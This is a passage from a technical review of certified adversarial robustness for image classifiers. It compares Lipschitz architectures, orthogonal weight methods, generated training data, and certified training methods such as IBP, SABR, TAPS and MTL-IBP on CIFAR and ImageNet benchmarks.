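|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with 12 blocks | Starting point | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Add 8 spatial-mixing blocks after the convolutions | No | 70.2% | 41.2% |
| Add a spatial-mixing block after every convolution | No | 70.3% | 41.7% |
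| Add 8 dense layers | Yes | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Add 16 dense layers instead | No | 73.7% | 44.0% |
| Make the weights between the convolutions and the dense layers orthogonal | Yes | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Make the 8 dense layers orthogonal and residual | Yes | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Use generated training images better | Yes | 78.1% | 50.1% |

The spatial-mixing blocks combine information from distant parts of the image. They stand in for transformer attention, which has no Lipschitz bound in its standard form. They made almost no difference, even in versions with more parameters.

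Dense layers, which connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer, helped much more. Adding eight of them with 2,048 neurons each, or about 34 million weights in total, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points. Another eight added only 0.3 points, similar to the diminishing returns Hu and colleagues had seen with convolutional blocks.

They conclude that dense layers add capacity without much overfitting. The test results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because a larger network can do better on new images even when it overfits, as Rice and colleagues' widest network did. Certified training accuracy with 0, 8 and 16 dense layers would have shown whether the extra weights improved the fit.

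### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. For a stack of orthogonal matrices, multiplying the individual constants therefore gives the exact Lipschitz constant of the whole stack, not just an upper bound. Hu and colleagues produce an orthogonal matrix from a matrix of free parameters V by factoring VVᵀ into LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and using L⁻¹V as the weights. This amounts to taking the rows of V in turn, removing whatever overlaps with earlier rows and scaling the remainder to length 1.

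They compared seven kinds of dense layer in otherwise identical networks with the final training data. This method and one based on matrix exponentials both reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. A third orthogonal method, the Cayley transform, reached 77.2%. Ordinary dense layers with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants reached 77.0%. Three designs that keep the constant at or below 1 without orthogonal weights reached 75.4% to 76.1%.

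The ordinary layers have unrestricted weights and can represent every orthogonal matrix, so their lower accuracy is probably an optimization problem. They started slowly, then overtook two of the 1-Lipschitz designs after roughly 300 to 600 epochs. Hu and colleagues explain that the penalty takes many steps to make a large matrix nearly orthogonal. Slow training may therefore account for some of the apparent lack of capacity in Lipschitz networks.

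Lai and colleagues' results point the same way. Their layer computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which reflects some directions and leaves the rest alone. A single layer of this kind can produce only symmetric orthogonal matrices, a small part of the full set. In networks of 68 million parameters trained with generated images, it still reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 77.7% for the Cayley transform and 76.6% for Hu and colleagues' factorization. Restricting what each layer can represent did no visible harm.

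### Are generated images easier to fit?

Generated images made the largest difference. Hu and colleagues produced them with diffusion models trained on the same dataset, and in some runs used an ordinary classifier to discard the fifth of the images whose labels looked least plausible. The table gives certified test accuracy at 36/255 for the final architecture.

| Image generator | Filtered? | Real : generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
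|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 : 0 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| Older | No | 1 : 1 | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Older | Yes | 1 : 1 | 75.9% | 47.6% |
| Newer | No | 1 : 1 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| Newer | Yes | 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| Newer | Yes | 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| Newer | Yes | 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Newer | Yes | 0 : 1 | 75.4% | 47.6% |

When trained only on real images, the enlarged network did worse (69.2%) than the original LiResNet trained with generated images (70.0%). Every step of the comparison above used generated images, so it doesn't show that dense layers would help a network trained only on the 50,000 real ones.

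Hu and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. In their view, an underfitting network uses much of its capacity to memorize hard examples, such as outliers and images close to the decision boundary, and memorizing these doesn't make it more robust. Mixing in easier images leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary.

They did not test this. Their only evidence is a remark that training accuracy rises faster on generated images, which supports the claim that those images are easier but doesn't show anything about capacity. Filtering out images with the wrong labels helped, particularly on CIFAR-100, but that should help under any theory. A proper test might remove the hardest real images, or compare equal numbers of easy and hard generated ones.

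The same results could come from less memorization. At a ratio of 1 to 3, only 256 of the 1,024 images in each batch are real, so over the same number of steps the network sees each real image a quarter as often. Hu and colleagues say that the network overfitted when they trained it on generated images alone. That is hard to explain by underfitting, although easy images are presumably the ones a limited network could overfit. The network trained on generated images alone still beat the one trained on real images alone by 6.2 points.

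### Scaling to billions of parameters

If slack and slow training limited earlier networks, a network made entirely of orthogonal layers that can be trained efficiently should keep improving as it grows. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such a network in *LipNeXt*. Most earlier methods recompute each orthogonal matrix from free parameters throughout training, which takes a lot of computation for large matrices. LipNeXt instead stores the orthogonal matrix W itself and updates it directly to another orthogonal matrix at every step.

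An ordinary gradient step would break orthogonality. LipNeXt first removes the part of the gradient ∇ that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices:

G = ∇ − W · (Wᵀ∇ + ∇ᵀW)/2

The product WᵀG is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is its negative, and the exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. In its basic form, with η as the learning rate, the update is therefore

new W = W · exp(−η WᵀG)

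In two dimensions the exponential is just a rotation by a small angle, so training turns the weights without stretching them.

Matrix exponentials are slow to compute, but the steps are small enough that the first few terms of the series are sufficient. For the smallest updates, LipNeXt uses exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2. In two dimensions, this approximation makes a rotation by an angle a stretch vectors by a factor of about 1 + a⁴/8. At the largest angle for which LipNeXt uses it, the error is about two parts in ten million per step, which could build up to 0.2% over 10,000 steps. LipNeXt therefore resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch. Leaving out this correction lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

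The rest of the network also avoids slack. Instead of using convolutions, it shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. Small changes to the input therefore keep their full length until the final pooling layer.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained networks of different shapes on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and certified them at radius 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. The parameter counts below are approximate, since the count grows with depth times width squared.

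| Blocks | Width | Parameters | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 1,456 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 64 million | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.7% |
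| 64 | 2,048 | 512 million | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Widening the network enough to double its parameters added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy each time, with no sign of levelling off. The first three doublings of depth added 2.3, 1.5 and 0.7 points, and the fourth subtracted 0.1.

That last figure, 26.8%, is doubtful because the paper's separate comparison of billion-parameter networks lists the same shape, 128 blocks of width 2,048, with a certified accuracy of 28.9%. If the higher figure is right, depth was still helping at 128 blocks. Either way, the gains continued well beyond the dozen blocks at which LiResNet levelled off, as Hu and colleagues' slack hypothesis predicts. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because LipNeXt also has a different optimizer and activation function, and these results come from a different dataset. If the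 lower figure is right, slack probably didn't cause LipNeXt's plateau, because LipNeXt has so little of it. Very deep networks may just be harder to train.

On all 1,000 classes, increasing LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255 and from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1. LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, had reached 35.0% and 14.2% at the same radii. None of these networks used generated images. Lai and colleagues' network, with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6% at radius 36/255 without generated images and 40.7% with them, slightly better than the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt.

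Parameter counts are a poor guide to effective capacity when architectures differ. On Tiny ImageNet, an older Lipschitz network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of test images at 36/255, while LipNeXt certified 32.0% with 64 million. Much of the improvement evidently comes from the architecture and training method.

Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt trains in reduced numerical precision, so whether its Lipschitz constant and certificates are valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The penalty-based networks estimate each layer's constant with an iterative method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large.

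### When a larger network certifies fewer images

LipNeXt's results are also evidence against a general shortage of capacity. The table shows how they changed when Hu, Hu and Fredrikson widened the network. The first three rows compare 64 million with 256 million parameters, without generated images. The last row compares 256 million with 512 million, with generated images.

| Training data | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
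|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% → 85.0% | 71.2% → 73.2% | 59.2% → 58.8% | 45.9% → 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.3% → 57.4% | 41.3% → 44.1% | 30.5% → 31.9% | 21.8% → 22.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 42.5% → 45.5% | 32.0% → 35.0% | 21.8% → 25.9% | 15.2% → 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 88.2% → 92.7% | 79.2% → 81.7% | 68.0% → 68.6% | 54.9% → 55.8% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, the larger network certified more images at the smallest radius and fewer at the largest. The 0.4-point change at 72/255 could be noise in a test set of 10,000 images, but the 2.6-point drop at 108/255 is less likely to be. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson say that further scaling kept raising accuracy on unaltered images while certified accuracy fell. They call this robust overfitting and attribute it to the small dataset.

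Rice and colleagues used the term "robust overfitting" for a decline in robust test accuracy during training. The LipNeXt result compares two networks of different sizes and doesn't show whether either got worse during training. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, a wider network had better robust test accuracy, so the LipNeXt result and robust overfitting may have different causes.

The fall at 108/255 would count as overfitting in the broader sense if the larger network fitted its training images at least as well at that radius as the smaller one did, because the generalization gap would then have widened by at least 2.6 points. We can't check this without certified training accuracies. The larger network may instead classify more images correctly but give fewer of them a wide margin. AOL, another architecture in the same comparison, shows the opposite pattern, with only 71.6% accuracy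 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 49.0% certified at 108/255. A loss that required wider margins might recover some of the certified accuracy that the larger LipNeXt lost at this radius.

Dataset size can't be the whole explanation either. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, with a tenth as many per class, yet the larger network did better on it at every radius. CIFAR-100 is harder, so the network probably hadn't fitted it closely even with 256 million parameters, but had begun to memorize CIFAR-10. If so, an architecture that is too small for one dataset can be too large for another, and it can be too large at one radius but not at a smaller one.

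Training on generated images helped most where the extra capacity had hurt. For the network with 256 million parameters, it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.0 points at a radius of 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. With these images, doubling the parameters improved the results at all three radii. We would expect this if the larger network had been memorizing its training images.

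Hu and colleagues' theory that easier images free up capacity also predicts an improvement, but generated images should then help small networks most, whereas they should help large networks more if they work by preventing memorization. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report results with generated images only for the networks with 256 million and 512 million parameters. Training the 64-million-parameter network on the same mixture would take fairly little compute and would help show which theory is right.

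## Is the shortfall in Lipschitz networks a shortage of data instead?

The case for a capacity shortage in Lipschitz networks rests mostly on test results. Prach and Lampert also measured certified accuracy on the training images, and they came to the opposite conclusion. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, their 1-Lipschitz convolutional network certified 93% of the training images but only 62% of the test images. In terms of errors:

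38% test error = 7% training error + a gap of 31 points.

If the gap between training and test accuracy stayed the same, fitting the training data perfectly would remove only 7 of the 38 points. The network also reached 93% training accuracy despite data augmentation.

### How closely can a Lipschitz network fit?

Prach and Lampert then tried to overfit CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network and an MLP, a stack of fully connected layers, for 3,000 epochs without augmentation. Their loss subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before the usual calculation, so it becomes small only when that score exceeds the others by more than the offset. For this experiment, they raised the offset from their usual 1/4 to √2, the margin that certifies an image at radius 1.

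Both networks fitted the training images robustly, and the MLP certified almost all of them even at radius 1. Both did much worse on the test images at every radius. Fitting this closely seemed to take many epochs, so a shorter run could make the same network appear to lack capacity.

Lai and colleagues concluded instead that Lipschitz networks lack the capacity to learn wide margins, because putting more weight on a loss term that rewards such margins had little effect. But Prach and Lampert's MLP had a margin above 1.41 on almost all of its training images. Capacity may well limit margins wider than that, but certified accuracy at the usual radii doesn't depend on them.

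Augmentation can produce apparent underfitting. On CIFAR-10 reduced to 16 directions, it lowered certified training accuracy from 97% to 64%. The effect must be much smaller on the full images, where that accuracy is already 93% and can rise by at most 7 points.

*Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025) tested expressiveness by changing the activation function. Networks that use the common MaxMin (or MinMax) activation cannot represent some 1-Lipschitz functions of one variable. Prach designed a zigzag-shaped replacement that can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces. It fitted a zigzag curve far more closely than MaxMin did, but it made little difference on images, where certified accuracy at 36/255 rose in seven of nine comparisons, by at most 0.9 points.

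The starting values of the new activation's parameters mattered much more. With one type of layer, a poor choice cut certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.7% to 51.2%, even though the network could represent the same functions. Some of the apparent lack of capacity in Lipschitz networks may therefore be due to poor optimization.

The architecture doesn't prevent ordinary generalization either. In another experiment, Prach and Lampert divided the class scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t before computing the loss. With t = 0, the overall size of the scores no longer affected the loss, and the network classified 93.2% of unaltered test images correctly but certified none of them. With t = 0.1, the same architecture classified 76.8% correctly and certified 61.7%. No value of t gave good results on both measures.

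So these networks can fit their training images robustly, and they can generalize without being robust, but neither result shows that they could do both at once, even with unlimited data. Prach and Lampert similarly caution that enough capacity for 50,000 images may not be enough for the whole distribution those images come from. They expect larger networks to help once training sets grow by a few orders of magnitude.

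### Why a robust fit can fail on new images

Prach and Lampert prove that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists and the learner has unlimited capacity. In their example, each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, so together they specify a corner of a hypercube. A fixed function φ labels every corner +1 or −1, and the last coordinate is the corner's label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

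Ordinary classification is easy here because the sign of the last coordinate is always the label. But an attacker who can change the input by δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to find the label from the corner given by the first d − 1 coordinates. It can round each of these back to +1 or −1 and apply φ, which gives the right label after any change smaller than 1.

The difficulty is learning φ. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the labels of the corners in the training set reveal nothing about the others. A learner with n training examples knows at most n of the 2ᵈ⁻¹ corners and can only guess the rest, so

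average robust error ≥ ½ × (1 − n/2ᵈ⁻¹).

For n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, Prach and Lampert's construction uses d = 23 coordinates, far fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. This gives about 4.2 million corners, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Average robust accuracy therefore can't exceed about 50.6%, barely better than guessing.

A learner could still fit the training set perfectly. The corners are at least 2 apart, so it could memorize a label for each training corner and be robust around all of them. All of its test error would then come from the generalization gap, and extra capacity would not help.

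The theorem describes a worst case, since real image labels don't behave like random functions. Prach and Lampert also prove an upper limit on the data needed in the ℓ∞ norm. If a classifier robust at radius δ exists, then a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, needs at most 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2. For CIFAR-10 images and δ = 8/255, that number has more than 4,600 digits. Neither result gives a useful estimate of how much data CIFAR-10 needs.

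To see whether CIFAR-10 resembles the hypercube, Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on different subsets of the components, both with augmentation:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | Certified training accuracy | Certified test accuracy |
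|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 correspond to the hypercube's last coordinate. They hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% test accuracy with them, while the 1-Lipschitz network does no better than chance. The first 16 components vary a lot but predict the class of a new image poorly. A robust network has to rely on large features, but some of the most useful information in CIFAR-10 is in small ones.

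The small size of components 513 to 3,072 may not fully explain the 9% on the training images, though. CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the typical distance between two images in these components alone is about √(2 × 0.02 × 3,072 × 0.25²) ≈ 2.8. Two images with different labels need to be only 0.28 apart for their balls of radius 36/255 not to overlap. Many smooth images are presumably closer together than average, but a robust fit to a good share of the training images should be possible. Either augmentation made such a fit much harder, or training failed to find it. The 1-Lipschitz network seems to have underfitted this part of the data.

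### Five points per doubling

Prach and Lampert also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets so every network got the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified test accuracy. Going from 48 images to 50,000 takes about ten doublings, so accuracy that starts near the chance level of 10% would reach around 60%, close to what they observed.

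The trend can't continue to 100%, and on MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high, the curve flattened. On CIFAR-100, the curve was almost flat at the start, when there were very few images. The MLP and the convolutional network performed about equally well after long training, which is surprising because convolutional layers help a lot in ordinary image classification.

Longer training on the same images helped much less than adding data did. Prach and Lampert varied the number of epochs from 24 to 30,000, and the gains in certified test accuracy shrank as training got longer. If these networks had only needed more time to fit their training images, and a better fit carried over to new images, the longest runs should have helped more.

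Prach and Lampert offer two rough explanations for the steady gain per doubling. In one, only a few training images, such as the nearest ones, affect the prediction for a given test image. The chance that the nth training image is among them is proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these chances grows roughly as the logarithm of n.

The other explanation is based on the distance from a test image to its nearest training image. If the images behave like points in a D-dimensional space, this distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of training images. D is estimated at about 28 for CIFAR-10, so doubling the dataset would bring the nearest training image only about 2.4% closer, and reaching a distance of about 1 would take about 10³¹ images.

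The same formula gives a typical distance of about 9 for 50,000 images, over 60 times the standard radius of 0.14. A robust fit guarantees a correct label only within a small ball around each training image, and almost every test image lies far outside all of them.

### Generated images on four architectures

Real CIFAR-10 images are scarce, so researchers generate more. Prach and Lampert's networks kept improving with up to a million generated images, but with diminishing returns because the networks stayed the same size. They point out that Hu and colleagues got better results with a larger, carefully designed network, though the lower quality of generated images could also explain part of the slowdown.

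The broadest test comes from Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. They trained four Lipschitz architectures on CIFAR-10 with up to 10 million images from a generator that had seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. ℓ∞-dist Net and SortNet limit changes in the ℓ∞ norm, and the experiments certified them at 8/255. LOT and GloroNet use the ℓ2 norm, with a radius of 36/255, and the GloroNet models are versions of LiResNet. Each epoch had the same number of images as before, but 70% of them were generated. A selection of the certified test accuracies:

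| Network | Epochs | Real images only | With generated images | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 34.00% | 37.53% | 3.53 |
| SortNet with dropout | 3,000 | 39.72% | 41.32% | 1.60 |
| SortNet without dropout | 3,000 | 37.44% | 41.71% | 4.27 |
| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 36.50% | 41.78% | 5.28 |
| LOT, small | 600 | 63.81% | 68.07% | 4.26 |
| LOT, large | 200 | 64.53% | 67.58% | 3.05 |
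| LOT, large | 600 | 64.39% | 69.05% | 4.66 |
| GloroNet, smallest | 2,400 | 64.14% | 66.60% | 2.46 |
| GloroNet, large | 800 | 65.09% | 67.06% | 1.97 |
| GloroNet, large | 2,400 | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.91 |

Every architecture improved with generated images. On CIFAR-100, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%. The gains are slightly overstated, because the column for generated images shows the best result from runs with 1, 5 and 10 million of them. Altstidl and colleagues also warn that a different random seed or a small change in settings can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

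Tripling the training time changed the scores of the large LOT and GloroNet models by less than 0.2 points with only real images, but raised them by 1.5 and 1.1 points, respectively, with generated images. If these networks had been underfitting the real images, longer training on those images alone should have helped.

The networks that started with the largest generalization gaps gained the most from generated images. Altstidl and colleagues measured this gap on unaltered images, so it isn't the gap in certified accuracy. The lines they fitted to gap and gain had similar slopes for all four architectures but different intercepts. Predicting the gain for a new architecture from its gap therefore requires first training at least one model of that type with generated images.

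SortNet is the clearest example, because the dropout in its standard version served mainly as a substitute for data. Dropout switches off random neurons during training to discourage memorization. Removing it widened the gap from 4.16 to 12.89 points and lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. Once Altstidl and colleagues added generated images, the version without dropout did slightly better, at 41.71% against 41.32%.

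But the same figures show that SortNet also underfits. Without dropout, it classified 56.09% of unaltered test images correctly and, given the gap of 12.89 points, about 69% of unaltered training images. With dropout, it classified about 58% of the training images correctly. Certified accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on unaltered images, so certified training error was at least 31% without dropout and 42% with it. (The true errors could be somewhat lower if the measurements were taken with augmentation or dropout switched on.) SortNet had to withstand the much larger ℓ∞ perturbations, at the radius where interval-trained networks also fit worst.

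The gap on unaltered images can also be misleading. Generated images raised the certified accuracy of SortNet without dropout by 5.28 points in the longest run, while its accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed (54.81% before, 54.75% after). Its margins on new images widened. LOT's margins stayed similar, but it classified more test images correctly.

### Where the gains stop

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues later published an expanded version, *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, which tested datasets of 50,000 to 10 million generated images. For these four architectures, certified accuracy generally improved little beyond 1 million images, whatever the size of the network. In adversarial training, by contrast, going from 1 million to 100 million generated images had added about 2.5 points. Brau and colleagues instead write that certified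 accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, but they doubt this can go on indefinitely.

Adding 1 million generated images to the 50,000 real ones makes the dataset 21 times its original size, which is about 4.4 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, certified accuracy should rise by about 22 points. The large LOT model gained only 4.5 points from them, or about 1 point per doubling. Generated images may help much less than real ones, since the generator was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs. The networks may also have reached the limit of what they could fit.

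The second explanation has some support. Altstidl and colleagues report that adding enough generated images almost eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy on unaltered images in all four architectures. The large LOT model still misclassified about 19% of unaltered test images, so it must have misclassified nearly as large a share of its training images. Generated data turned an overfitting network into one that underfits, as we would expect from Prach and Lampert's caveat about capacity.

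If a shortage of data is the cause, making the network larger should help more when generated images are added to the training set. Going from the smallest to the largest LOT model added 0.6 points of certified accuracy with real images only and 1.0 with generated images added. For GloroNet, the gains were 1.1 and 1.5 points. In both cases the gain was 0.4 points larger with generated images, as expected, but this difference is small enough to be noise.

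Altstidl and colleagues also tried generated images with a method based on bound propagation, and it performed much worse. More data would do little for a network that already fits its training set badly, but underfitting alone wouldn't explain a severe decline. They call these results initial, and the training settings may not have suited the new mixture of images.

### A large gap without a late decline

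In their 2023 experiments, Altstidl and colleagues found that certified test accuracy at the last epoch was always within 0.5 points of its best value, compared with a drop of 8.2 points in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The largest drops occurred without generated images. Altstidl and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting was not a problem for the methods they tested. That is correct if overfitting means only a decline in test accuracy during training, but it doesn't mean that the networks generalized well.

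The gap between training and test accuracy can widen while test accuracy holds steady, if training accuracy rises. Prach and Lampert's results look much like this. Their gap was 31 points, and test accuracy rose slightly with longer training. What their networks memorized late in training apparently did little to improve accuracy on new images, but didn't reduce it.

Memorization may do less harm here because of the Lipschitz limit. An adversarially trained network can become less robust around new images while still classifying the unaltered versions correctly, because nothing limits how steeply its outputs change away from the training images. A 1-Lipschitz network can't exceed its limit anywhere, so its certified test accuracy falls only if its margins on the test images shrink. This explanation is speculative, and part of the result may have a simpler cause. If the learning rate falls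 close to zero by the end of training, the last checkpoints differ very little.

Early stopping would therefore barely help these networks. It would recover half a point at best, while the gap in Prach and Lampert's network was about sixty times as large.

### Why do generated images help?

Altstidl and colleagues think generated images help by closing the generalization gap. The network sees each real image less often and has many more images to fit, so memorizing individual ones is less useful. Hu and colleagues think instead that generated images help because they are easier to classify, which frees up capacity in an underfitting network. They point to work on ordinary classifiers, where adding too many generated images lowered test accuracy. They suggest this happened because hard examples, which help ordinary generalization, had become a smaller share of the data.

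The SortNet results favour the first explanation. Dropout reduces a network's effective capacity, so if easy images helped mainly by freeing up capacity, the version with dropout should have gained more from them. Instead, it gained 1.60 points, while the version without dropout gained 4.27. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also saw certified accuracy fall when they enlarged LipNeXt without generated data, which fits better with memorization.

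Varying the number of generated images also tests whether they help only because they are easy. Altstidl and colleagues drew their smaller sets at random from the same source and kept 70% of each epoch generated, so the average difficulty stayed about the same. Over 600 epochs, LOT trained on each generated image about 420 times with a set of 50,000, 21 times with 1 million and twice with 10 million. Accuracy kept improving up to about 1 million images, as we would expect if repetition leads to memorization. If only easiness mattered, 50,000 images should have worked about as well as 1 million. Easiness could still explain part of the benefit, particularly the gain from the first 50,000 images.

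A third possibility comes from adversarial training. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that even unrealistic images drawn from a Gaussian distribution could improve robustness. Such images may help by making the network behave smoothly between real images. A 1-Lipschitz network is already smooth everywhere, so they might not help it in the same way, but this would be easy to check.

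To separate the two main explanations, an experiment would have to vary the difficulty and the number of distinct images independently. Researchers could generate a large pool of images, score each by how early in training a separate network certifies it, and build four training sets with either 50,000 or 1 million generated images that are either easy or as hard as the real ones. They would train a small and a large network on each set, with the same proportion of real images and the same number of steps. If easy images free up capacity, 50,000 of them should provide most of the benefit, and the small network should gain more than the large one. If generated images work by preventing memorization, the million hard images should beat the 50,000 easy ones, and the large network should gain more.

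## Which remedies work for certified training, and which remedies for overfitting backfire?

Since IBP training penalizes some robust images as if the network had misclassified them, relaxing the bound should make the training data easier to fit. Most recent methods do this by combining interval bounds with an attack, which gives a loss between adversarial training's lower estimate and IBP's upper bound.

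### How SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP relax the bound

SABR propagates intervals from a small box instead of the whole perturbation ball. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the steps, for a radius ε and a ratio λ between 0 and 1:

1. Run an attack on the image x to find a damaging input x′ in the ball.
2. If necessary, move x′ towards x until no colour value differs from the original by more than (1 − λ)ε.
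3. Draw a box of radius λε around the result. This box always fits inside the original ball.
4. Propagate the box through the network with IBP and compute the loss from the bounds.

The two-input network discussed earlier shows the effect. Its margin was 2x₁, and the image had a margin of 3ε. The true worst case was ε, but IBP gave −ε. An attack lowers x₁ by ε, and the second step reduces that change to (1 − λ)ε, which leaves a margin of ε + 2λε. IBP then subtracts 4λε for the small box:

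SABR bound = ε + 2λε − 4λε = ε − 2λε.

The bound equals IBP's −ε at λ = 1 and the attack's ε at λ = 0. It is positive for any λ below 0.5, so the loss is no longer computed as if this robust image were misclassified.

The small box leaves out nearly all of the ball, covering only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume on CIFAR-10 when λ = 0.1. SABR therefore depends on the attack finding the right region, and a low SABR loss does not guarantee robustness in the rest of the ball.

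TAPS splits the network in two and runs IBP through the first part, which gives a box of possible values at the split. An attack then searches this box for the point that produces the worst output from the second part, with a separate search for each class. The box is too large, which raises the estimate of the worst-case loss, but the search may miss the worst point, which lowers it. The two errors therefore partly cancel.

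In the two-input example, TAPS would gain nothing from a split between the two layers, because only one linear layer would remain and IBP is already exact for a single linear layer. TAPS needs more layers after the split, and its many attacks make it slow. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training a network took Mao and colleagues about 31 hours with TAPS and about three with IBP. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box and then applies TAPS.

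MTL-IBP is the simplest of these methods. It computes both losses and adds them with a weight τ:

loss = (1 − τ) · PGD loss + τ · IBP loss.

Mao and colleagues tuned all of these methods on the same seven-layer network. These are their test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Unaltered images, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unaltered images, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
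| TAPS | 74.4% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| STAPS | 77.1% | 64.2% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by 8.4 points in certified accuracy and 11.3 points in accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, it gains 5.8 points on unaltered images but almost nothing in certified accuracy. Over three random seeds, IBP averaged 35.0% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.2%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2 points. Failure to prove robustness can't explain why certified accuracy barely rose, because accuracy under attack rose by only half a point. Nearly all of the additional images that MTL-IBP classifies correctly at 8/255 are vulnerable to an attack.

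### From easy to fit to easy to certify

MTL-IBP reduces to adversarial training when the interval bounds get no weight, and becomes IBP when they get all of it. Adversarial training fits the data well but produces networks that verifiers can hardly certify. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, the best settings moved towards IBP as the radius grew. From 2/255 to 8/255, the best MTL-IBP weight rose from 0.01 to 0.5 and the best SABR ratio from 0.1 to 0.7, while the number of ReLU layers covered by the TAPS attack fell from five to one.

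Even a weight of 0.01 can give the IBP loss substantial influence, because this loss can be very large when the bounds are loose. If the IBP loss were 100 times the PGD loss, the two terms would contribute about equally.

The next table covers the range between the extremes at 2/255 and gives the share of test images that each verifier could certify. The complete verifier repeatedly splits unstable neurons into "on" and "off" cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

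| Training method | IBP bounds alone | CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| TAPS | 28.2% | 50.1% | 61.3% | 62.6% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

IBP alone certifies almost no images for the MTL-IBP network, but a complete verifier certifies more images for this network than for any of the others. The share of images that withstand the attack but are not proven robust grows from 0.1% for the IBP network to 3.3% for the MTL-IBP network.

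With adversarial training alone, accuracy under attack reaches 72.4%, but almost none of the predictions can be proved robust. De Palma ran a complete verifier on an adversarially trained network of the same type and certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At the best weight, further gains in robustness would lose more proofs than they add.

These results are all from test data. The higher accuracy on unaltered images suggests that the relaxed losses are easier to fit, but certified accuracy on the training set would be more direct evidence.

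### Does less regularization help?

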